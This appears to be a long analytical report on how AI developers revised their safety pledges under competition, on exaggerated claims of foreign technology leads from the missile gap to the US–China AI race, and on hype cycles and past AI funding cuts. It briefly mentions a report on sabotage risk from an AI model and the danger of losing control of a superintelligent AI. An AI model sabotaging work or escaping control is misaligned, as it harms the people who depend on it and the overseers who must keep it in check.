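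Other companies have similar provisions. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

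There is a reasonable case for such clauses, since withholding a dangerous ability does little good if it is already freely available elsewhere. But the clauses also tie companies' standards to one another. Suppose two companies take turns revising their standards, each allowing itself 5% more risk than the other currently takes. After ten revisions, the risk is 63% higher, although no single step was large. OpenAI's conditions would prevent this if it followed them strictly, because a company that always stays safer than its rival can't push the rival's standard down.

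### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped this pledge.

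Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon, and more powerful models were available by the time a slower laboratory study had finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, no company alone could provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

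Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of the technology, and the more responsible ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. It concedes in the current version that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

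This is better evidence that competition changed a promise than anything in the Siri or Llama 4 cases, because the company itself said so. But companies may find it easier to blame competitors than to admit that a safeguard would cost too much.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked because it had an escape clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened the clause to cover any rival about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 keeps the safeguards Anthropic already had but changes how it decides on future ones. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and might lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but now it will adopt the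 stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause. A commenter replied that employees had explicitly told him so more than a dozen times. If he remembers correctly, those employees were overpromising even before the company changed its policy, and they could have known this by reading the footnote.

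### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic is partly right to argue that restraint by one company may only give its rivals the lead. In the opening example with a 30% risk, a developer that becomes careful while its rival stays careless does worse, expecting 30 instead of 45.5.

But in this example, a lone pause doesn't make the world less safe. The chance of at least one setback falls from 51% to 30%, and the careful developer still wins 30% of the time. The case against pausing alone needs some benefit of staying at the front that the example leaves out, such as safety research that only a company with the best models can do, or influence over laws that it would lose by falling behind. Anthropic relies on these benefits. They are plausible, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily check how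 much its being at the front helps.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. In October 2026, Anthropic did plan a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In an essay explaining the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers choose to do. The decision is closer to a lone pause, although it concerned general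 release, whereas the old pledge had covered training too. It will still be a useful test of whether competitors slow down, carry on as before or hurry to take Anthropic's customers.

### Learning or retreat?

When companies are criticized for revising their rules, they reply that a rule written before anyone understood the technology is bound to contain mistakes. This is true, and a company that could never correct its rules would write very cautious ones. Williams and Freund think that keeping the pledge would have given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They were critical at first but concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

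Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with the reason for each, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a change adapts a safety commitment or weakens it. Anthropic does this, while xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for the changes described above. Published reasons are not enough, though, because a company can give a good reason that isn't its real one.

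When a company changes a safety promise, it helps to ask whether it learned something it could not have known when it made the promise. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests counts as something learned. Competition counts only partly, if at all, because Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023 and wrote an escape clause about them. Learning should also produce a better rule, not just a looser one. If Google DeepMind had found that doubling the pace of research was the wrong threshold, it could have chosen another number.

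The timing of a retreat is also revealing, because a company tends to change a rule just before the rule would constrain it. Anthropic's version history (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. It put safeguards at that level into effect the same month. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed both the threshold and the obligation.

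Neither example proves bad faith. People often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it, and in the second case Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model. But we would expect the same timing if the company were backing away from its promise, so it needs other evidence to show that it was learning.

Anthropic has published the risk reports it promised when it replaced its earlier commitments, including its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, which lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company also met one of its new goals almost three months early by building an automated system that searches for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. However, Anthropic both chose this goal and decided whether it had been met. Version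 3.0 of the policy requires outside reviewers for risk reports only in certain circumstances, though since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request such a review.

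## Claims that another country is ahead

A company has reason to tell customers that it is ahead, but when it wants money from its own government, it may do better to say that a foreign rival is ahead. Researchers and government agencies can have the same incentive. A claimed gap is a lead that someone attributes to a rival to justify spending, faster development or lighter rules at home. The people who announce the gap often benefit whether or not it is real.

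A claim that another country is ahead usually starts with something true, such as that country's published plan to build a new kind of machine within ten years. Experts elsewhere describe the plan as though the machine already existed, and agencies and companies cite the experts when they ask for funds. The country that published the plan then sees a large foreign programme directed against it and concludes that it is in a race.

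Officials can take part in this without believing the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new programme costs 1, and that it would prevent a loss of 100 if the gap is real. The programme is then worth its cost whenever the chance of a real gap exceeds 1%, so an official who is 95% sure that the alarm is false should still approve it. But this leaves out the rival's reaction. Suppose that if the gap is imaginary, the programme has a 20% chance of provoking a real race that costs 50. If p is the chance that the gap is real, the programme is worthwhile only if

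100 × p > 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 × 50,

which means that p must be above 10%. The same official should now refuse.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

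American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy had already ordered ten more missile submarines and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, so the new government expanded its forces while doubting the reason it had given voters. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. Many historians think the real gap, which favoured the United States, was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

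### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a new generation of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and ran for ten years. Its planners wanted machines that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. One target was automatic translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. Another was a computer that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when existing machines managed about 10,000. (An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal.)

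Historians describe the project's purpose differently. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* calls it an effort to overtake the American computer industry. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) says that it was the first of Japan's postwar national computing projects organized around basic research, and that it included no plans for commercial products. In a later reassessment, Garvey describes it as open, international and free from corporate profit motives. The lack of planned products is good evidence that Japan was not about to take over the market. But the ministry's job was to help Japanese industry, and computer manufacturers supplied many of the researchers, so calling the project free from corporate profit motives seems too strong.

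Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist, did the most to present the project as a threat. He was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that imitate specialists' judgement by applying rules learned from them. The Japanese planners had consulted him, and their project drew loosely on his ideas. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum gave a keynote speech in Tokyo praising the project and calling for more international collaboration, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it.

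In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of wealth. In their view, Japan had to dominate computing because it had few natural resources, so its project was a bid to become the world's leading industrial power. They warned that the United States might be left with "the role of the first great postindustrial agrarian society", and they called for a large national project in response. In a 1984 newspaper review, *Computers that think in Japanese?*, Birss called the book "a call to arms" and reported that the British electronics entrepreneur Sir Clive Sinclair had endorsed it.

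At most, the argument explains why Japan would want to lead in AI. It gives no reason to think the project would succeed. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar point in a review at the time, noting that leading American researchers had said in 1958 that they were already close to what Japan now hoped to achieve.

Garvey believes that Feigenbaum deliberately used Japan to revive funding for AI, which the American military had cut in the 1970s. Feigenbaum stood to gain, since his field was expert systems. But he could have sincerely admired Japan's project and also feared it, so the contrast between the speech in Tokyo and the tour at home doesn't prove he was bluffing. The fear also had some basis, because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade.

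### How the threat helped to sell a programme

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives an unusually detailed account of how DARPA used a claim that another country was ahead. DARPA funds research for the Pentagon and had paid for much of America's work on AI. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted a large increase in funding because he thought recent work on chips, computer design and AI was ready to use. He proposed the increase to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in autumn 1981, just as the Japanese were presenting their plans.

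Cooper came to believe the Fifth Generation was not a major threat. He thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation, and he doubted its technical approach. But the project gave him what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever" for getting new money. Michael Dertouzos, who ran a computing laboratory at MIT, was more alarmed. When he heard of the Japanese plan, he recalled, "I got on the horn and started screaming."

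Kahn first proposed the programme in September 1982, and justified it by competition with Japan. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on "generic AI based technology", and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the May 1983 version, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the main rival. Kahn had added military uses, which Cooper needed to persuade Congress, but the research was still on chips, computer design and AI. It would probably have changed more if the Japanese project had been the real reason for the programme.

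Cooper also used DARPA's budget to pay for a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The study was meant partly to win support for the programme within the Defense Department. Congress might have mistaken the panel's findings for independent advice, though this doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

Japan was one of several influences. President Reagan was rapidly increasing the defence budget, and the Falklands War of 1982 had shown what "smart" weapons could do. Feigenbaum later said that his book had "a huge influence" on the programme by winning over congressional staff. He had some interest in saying so, but his account fits what Cooper was doing. The claimed gap probably helped Kahn get the money sooner, and perhaps more of it, for a programme he wanted anyway.

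To get the funding, Kahn had to make promises. He planned machines that would make 100 million inferences a second by 1990, which meant becoming almost four times faster every year for seven years. That speed matched the lower end of Japan's target, with a deadline two years earlier. He also planned software that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office, or 500 in a noisy cockpit, and software that could recognize military hardware a mile away with 90% accuracy. Kahn had wanted to fund promising research without saying exactly what would come of it, but Cooper insisted on measurable goals because he did not think Congress would pay without them.

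In 1982 William Norris called a meeting of American industry leaders, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. Norris headed Control Data, which had once sued IBM over premature announcements. The leaders founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to carry out research that its member companies paid for and shared. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and the European Community with ESPRIT.

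### What the programmes cost and what they achieved

| Programme | Approximate budget | Main aim | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | $500 million over ten years | Computers that reason and understand language | On schedule, with a small follow-up project |
| MCC, United States, from 1983 | $300 million over eight years | Shared research on chips, software and computer design | The board voted to dissolve it in 2000 |
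| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–1993 | $1 billion over ten years | Machines that see, hear, speak and think | DARPA turned it into a programme for faster computers |
| Alvey, Britain, from 1983 | $500 million over five years | Stronger British research in computing and AI | The government paid for only a smaller successor |
| ESPRIT, European Community, from 1984 | $1.5 billion over its first five years | Joint research by European companies and universities | It continued in new phases until 1998 |

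By these figures, from Garvey and from Roland and Shiman, the four Western programmes together spent more than ten times as much a year as the Japanese project they were supposed to answer. DARPA's entire 1981 budget of $576 million was larger than the Fifth Generation's ten-year budget, though it covered all kinds of technology, not just computing. Kahn's statement that Japan would outspend the United States five to one may have been true of "generic AI based technology", but few people outside the field could have known how narrow that category was.

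Other accounts give different figures. The Fifth Generation project spent a little over 50 billion yen, or about $200 million at the 1982 exchange rate and about $400 million at the 1992 rate. Garvey's higher figure of $500 million may reflect what the ministry planned to spend. Kahn first proposed $648 million to $730 million over six years for Strategic Computing, then $689 million for the first phase alone. The $1 billion figure covers the whole decade and excludes DARPA's existing spending on computing. The British and European totals include contributions from companies. Alvey, for example, received about £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry.

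Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, describes these programmes as a global arms race that lasted more than a decade. The Western governments responded to Japan and watched one another, but Japan did not respond with a larger programme. Garvey also writes that Strategic Computing's large budget inspired ESPRIT. This is doubtful, because the European Commission was already planning ESPRIT with electronics companies before DARPA announced Strategic Computing to Congress.

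By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built a computer with 512 processors that could make more than 100 million inferences a second, which met the low end of their speed target. They had also written an operating system and a programming language for computers with many processors, and a theorem prover that settled some open questions in algebra. But they didn't produce the promised translator or a machine that could hold a conversation. Ordinary computers had also improved so much that few companies wanted special ones for logical reasoning. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project's results were respectable for basic research. People called it a failure mainly because they compared it with the bid for world dominance that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described.

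Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing did not achieve the machine intelligence it had promised either, though they credit it with some remarkable technical successes. It helped pay for the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 simple processors, and for a speech recognizer at Carnegie Mellon University that could handle about 1,000 words by 1988. The recognizer was a real advance, but its vocabulary was only a tenth of what Kahn had promised. DARPA also produced DART, a planning program that helped American forces schedule transport during the Gulf War of 1991. Its robot vehicle could follow a road slowly, but the army had no use for it.

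A 1985 law to reduce the federal deficit disrupted funding for Strategic Computing. The programme's managers then dropped its weaker parts, moved the stronger ones into "high performance computing", and replaced the goal of machine intelligence with a list of scientific "grand challenges". According to War on the Rocks, DARPA left the programme "to fade into embarrassed obscurity". Because the name changed, nobody had to announce that the programme had failed, and it is hard to say when it ended.

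Alvey and ESPRIT taught companies and universities to work together but produced few products that could compete with American or Japanese ones. One person at a conference on Strategic Computing considered that programme already a success because "We've got the money." Garvey complains that American computer scientists called the Fifth Generation a failure without judging the Western programmes as strictly.

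### Is the race with China a fiction?

In 2017 China's government published a plan for the country to become a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Garvey, who had shown how Americans exaggerated Japan's plans, wrote in 2018 that the Chinese plan "explicitly states the nation's goal of world domination in AI".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes (quoted in Amadori et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). In his view, almost everyone who promotes the story is in the West, and many of them gain investment, influence or looser rules from it. He thinks the real race is between companies, most of them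 American.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of AI executives warning the US government about China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Companies have also cited China when opposing regulation.

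People who profit from a claim may still believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon after started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. He gains if others accept his forecast, but he probably believes it himself, since he invests according to it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not publicly appear to be trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They add that the American government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in an all-out race.

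Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would be dangerous in three ways. The United States might lose it. Fear that the other side was about to gain a decisive advantage might lead to war, even nuclear war. And developers in a hurry might lose control of an AI far more intelligent than they are. These dangers don't depend on whether China is racing now, so Rendall and colleagues could be wrong about China's intentions and still be right that a race would be a mistake.

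Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down when necessary to make its AI safe. Several theoretical models of AI races give this argument some support, because in them a leader can take more safety precautions when the gap is wide. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would not attack before the United States had finished and that American leaders would use their lead to improve safety.

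These sources are less independent of one another than they look. Rendall and colleagues cite both Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter and the joint paper on which the Transformer article draws. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of other academic and policy writing, does report similar criticisms, including that the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests. But judging whether the story is true requires evidence about China, not evidence about who tells the story and who profits from it.

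### Do the two countries compete?

The United States and China are competing over AI. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called on China to "secure a competitive edge in AI" (quoted in Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China*). Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China in order to slow it down. The Chinese authorities have reportedly warned AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, in case officials there detain them or press them for secrets.

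The size of China's effort is harder to establish. Amadori and colleagues write that the Chinese government has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, in AI and robotics. But the announcement they cite came from the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, which was offering loans and other finance over five years. That is real state support, but not $140 billion of government spending. Amadori and colleagues want to prevent a race, so the mistake doesn't help their case, and it shows how easily people can overstate a rival's programme when they repeat claims about it.

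Companies' spending suggests a large American advantage. According to Transformer, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much can't have referred to this kind of spending.

### Do they want the same decisive prize?

People who see a race between the United States and China usually expect a single decisive prize, superintelligence, whereas countries can compete in cars or aircraft for decades without a final winner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's version of the idea: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." In 2024 an official commission on relations with China advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

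China's published plans put little emphasis on AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for AI, is mostly about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. An article by China's main economic planning agency compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which it would probably have to do in a serious national attempt to build AGI.

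There are other ways to read this evidence. A government might keep such an attempt secret. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, even if the state's plans don't mention it. And China may have chosen to spread AI through its economy partly because it lacks the chips for anything else. In that case, it might become less restrained if its chip supply improved, so its present behaviour is only weak evidence of what it would do if it could catch up.

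The Biden and Trump administrations have both spoken of a race with China, but they have meant different things by it and drawn nearly opposite conclusions about chips. Members of the Biden administration worried that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and restricted chip exports. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to President Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and other officials in the Trump administration say that America will win if the world runs on American technology. On that view, it makes sense to sell chips to China.

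*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that people who favour racing more often say that China would race anyway than that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. This prediction about another government lets them set diplomacy aside, but the Chinese plans give it little support.

### Who is ahead?

Satellite photographs could settle whether there was a missile gap because missiles need launch sites, which analysts can count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Which country is ahead also depends on what people measure. The figures for papers and patents below come from an article published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

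| Measure | Country ahead | What the measure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest publicly available models, end of 2026 | United States | Models that companies have not released |
| Strongest downloadable models, end of 2026 | China | How much they owe to American models |
| Most-cited research papers, 2025 | United States | Whether companies use the research |
| Number of research papers, 2025 | China | Quality |
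| Patent filings, 2025 | China, with over 70% | Whether the patents are valuable |
| Companies' spending on data centres | United States | Whether the spending pays off |

The United States leads in AI models by some months. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which downloadable models repeatedly come close to the best ones within months. President Trump has said that the United States is "leading China, and all others". In American politics, the claim is therefore often that China is about to catch up, not that it is already ahead.

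One explanation for the narrow gap is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is a common technique, but both companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. oiip expects the race to depend on whether companies can stop others from reproducing their best models more cheaply.

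It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The two American companies have a stake in the answer, since they look better if their rivals are only copying them. To measure the effect, we would need to know how well the Chinese models would perform if they had not been trained on the American models' outputs.

If Chinese models are close behind American ones mainly because of copying, the small gap is poor evidence that China is about to win. Suppose American models improve by 10 points a month on some test, and Chinese companies can reproduce any result six months later by learning from those models. The Chinese models are then 60 points behind. If the Americans double their pace, the gap grows to 120 points, but the delay is still six months. Copying alone would never put China in front, and faster American progress would also make Chinese models improve faster.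 If Chinese companies' own research matters more, China could overtake, and stricter controls on copying would do less to stop it.

People who agree about the test scores can still disagree about how worried to be about a six-month lead. The lead could be enormously valuable if the first superintelligence gives its owner control over everyone else, but if AI is more like electricity, having the better technology for half a year matters little.

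Talk of a race may also affect what China does. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses make each other more severe. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to an American researcher quoted by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said that this made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is only one remark, and a decision in Beijing to pool the country's best chips for a single AGI project would be much stronger evidence that China had joined the race. Officials would then need to find out whether the American programme had prompted that decision.

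## What has followed when technologies disappointed

When a new technology falls short of its promises, investors and managers often use the hype cycle to predict what will happen next. The consultancy Gartner has published versions of this chart since 1995. Its line rises steeply, collapses and then climbs part of the way back, which suggests that a disappointing technology will partly recover. If most technologies did recover, a government could wait for the disappointment to pass, but otherwise it would need to find out what had gone wrong.

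### Fosdick's two curves and Gartner's one

Three years before Gartner's chart, the consultant Howard Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, drew one curve for how useful a technology was to companies' computing departments and another, which rose earlier, for how much publicity it received. IBM announced its database program DB2 in 1983, but companies couldn't make good use of it until 1987. By 1990 it dominated its market, and the press had moved on. Fosdick admitted that he had no figures to verify the curves. He explained the pattern by saying that trade groups paid him well to talk about the latest trends, whereas a talk on DB2 didn't pay, although thousands of people were using it.

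Fosdick says that Gartner took up his idea, often without crediting him. Jackie Fenn, the analyst who drew Gartner's chart, has named other influences, including theories of long economic cycles. Her chart has a single line with five phases, which Gartner describes roughly as follows. In the "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough attracts publicity. At the "peak of inflated expectations", there are a few successes and many failures. In the "trough of disillusionment", trials fail to deliver and interest sinks. On the "slope of enlightenment", companies release better versions and buyers learn what the technology is good for. On the "plateau of productivity", ordinary companies adopt it.

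The chart's line is supposed to measure expectations throughout. Cryptocurrency promoters are fond of the chart, but David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, agrees with a reader who suggested that the line actually follows Fosdick's publicity curve down into the trough and then switches to his usefulness curve. A technology that never becomes useful has no usefulness curve to switch to, so the right-hand side of the chart describes only technologies that succeeded.

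*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* cites Fenn as saying she meant the first chart as an "adopter beware" message. The chart later became a guide to when to invest, and the trough came to be seen as a chance for bold companies to get in before their competitors. Gartner's analysts argue about where each technology belongs on the chart. They try not to move one backwards, because that would look like admitting a mistake.

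### Do technologies follow the curve?

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), republished by Machine Learning Times, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany compared two decades of hype cycle charts with what had happened since. Some technologies on the 1995 chart, such as object-oriented programming, had become so common that nobody remarked on them. "Emergent computing" had vanished. Speech recognition had seemed almost ready but took decades longer. In a passage that Gerard quotes, Mullany concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle. People think it does because they remember the successes and unconsciously remember their predictions as better than they were. Gerard adds that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

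The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies move from excitement through despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. Together, these estimates imply that about half of these technologies fall into the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). The rest either spread without a crash or never generated enough excitement to have one.

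In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found "incongruences" with the company's reports. They suggest keeping the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, but looking for these patterns within established models of how technologies spread.

Other researchers have found the hype cycle. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five phases. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes a study of several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008. That study found signs of hype cycles in all three technologies it covered.

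The choice of sample could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose that 100 technologies fall into the trough, 40 recover, and Gartner drops the other 60 from its charts. Anyone who traces only the 40 survivors back will find that they all followed the curve. The choice of measure matters too, because statements about biofuels can rise, fall and rise again whether or not anyone ends up using the fuel.

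Technologies that attract hype differ in how they come through it. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns "vary a lot". It concludes that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact, such as hopes for the whole field and hopes for one project within it.

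*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 study, simulated a market in which people's expectations respond to a technology's performance and the media can amplify those expectations. Preliminary runs produced an overshoot, a slowdown in adoption and a recovery. The depth of the trough depended strongly on how responsive the media were, how slowly expectations adjusted and how fast the technology improved. The researchers had not yet fitted the model to data from any industry, so it shows that a hype cycle can happen but not how often. Adoption recovers in the model because the technology improves, which past hype cycles cannot guarantee.

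### Three ways to disappoint

A technology can disappoint by arriving late, never arriving, or hurting people. Officials may respond to the broken promise, to the harm, or to how the people responsible behaved afterwards. Punishing broken promises gives other companies a reason to promise less, whereas punishing only harm and concealment gives them a reason to be careful and open but lets them keep overpromising.

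### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and the researchers had chosen the sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation in important fields might be a reality in five years, perhaps three. American defence and intelligence agencies had a lot of Russian to read, and over the next decade or so the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation research.

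By 1964 the sponsors were worried about the lack of progress, and they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. In its 1966 report, ALPAC concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It cited a test in which people reading physics texts in raw machine translation were 21% slower than readers of human translations and had 29% lower comprehension, according to *The AI Winter, ALPAC, and an Interesting History*. The 1954 sentences had been more readable than the newer systems' output because they were simple or specially selected, and the committee called such results "deceptively encouraging".

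It also considered who would read the translations. The customer pays the higher price of a good translation only once, but a bad translation wastes every reader's time. According to the translation company Pangeanic, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

The committee counted something as machine translation only if no human had edited it. By that definition, it wrote, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". But the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission already had working systems. The quality of the translations was disappointing, but many readers were content because they got the information quickly.

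Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years and convinced other scientists that it was hopeless. For years, he writes, an interest in the field was "something to keep quiet about". In a later history, *Machine Translation*, he says that most funding stopped for about a decade and that research revived in the 1980s. Pangeanic considers the report's impact exaggerated, since some American projects continued, including one at Wayne State University.

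This was a response to a broken promise, since machine translation had hurt nobody. But the committee mainly asked whether the government was getting value for money, and might have reached the same conclusion if Dostert had promised nothing. Still, without his promise, the agencies might have spent less and waited longer before demanding results.

"Never" also turned out to be wrong. Anyone can now translate a web page for free, using programs that learn from enormous collections of text instead of following rules that linguists wrote. The committee had written only that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, which was true in 1966. Other people turned this into a claim that machine translation was impossible.

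### The Lighthill report

In 1957 the American AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), early successes led researchers to project "bold visions", which had become "excessive claims" by the time they reached the public. Britain's Science Research Council sought an outsider's opinion of the field from James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill wrote that no part of AI had yet produced "the major impact that was then promised".

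His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", which means that a program that plans by trying out possibilities soon has too many to try. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves in every position. To look five moves ahead for each side, a program must examine

30^10 ≈ 590 trillion

sequences. At a million a second, this takes almost 19 years, and looking one move further for each side takes 900 times as long. A method that solves a toy problem may therefore be useless for a real one.

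Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he criticised the research on robots that was supposed to connect them. The council cut its support for AI, and only a few British universities kept up substantial research. The cuts hurt the robotics group at Edinburgh, which had built a machine that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Generous funding did not return until the Alvey programme of 1983, Britain's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

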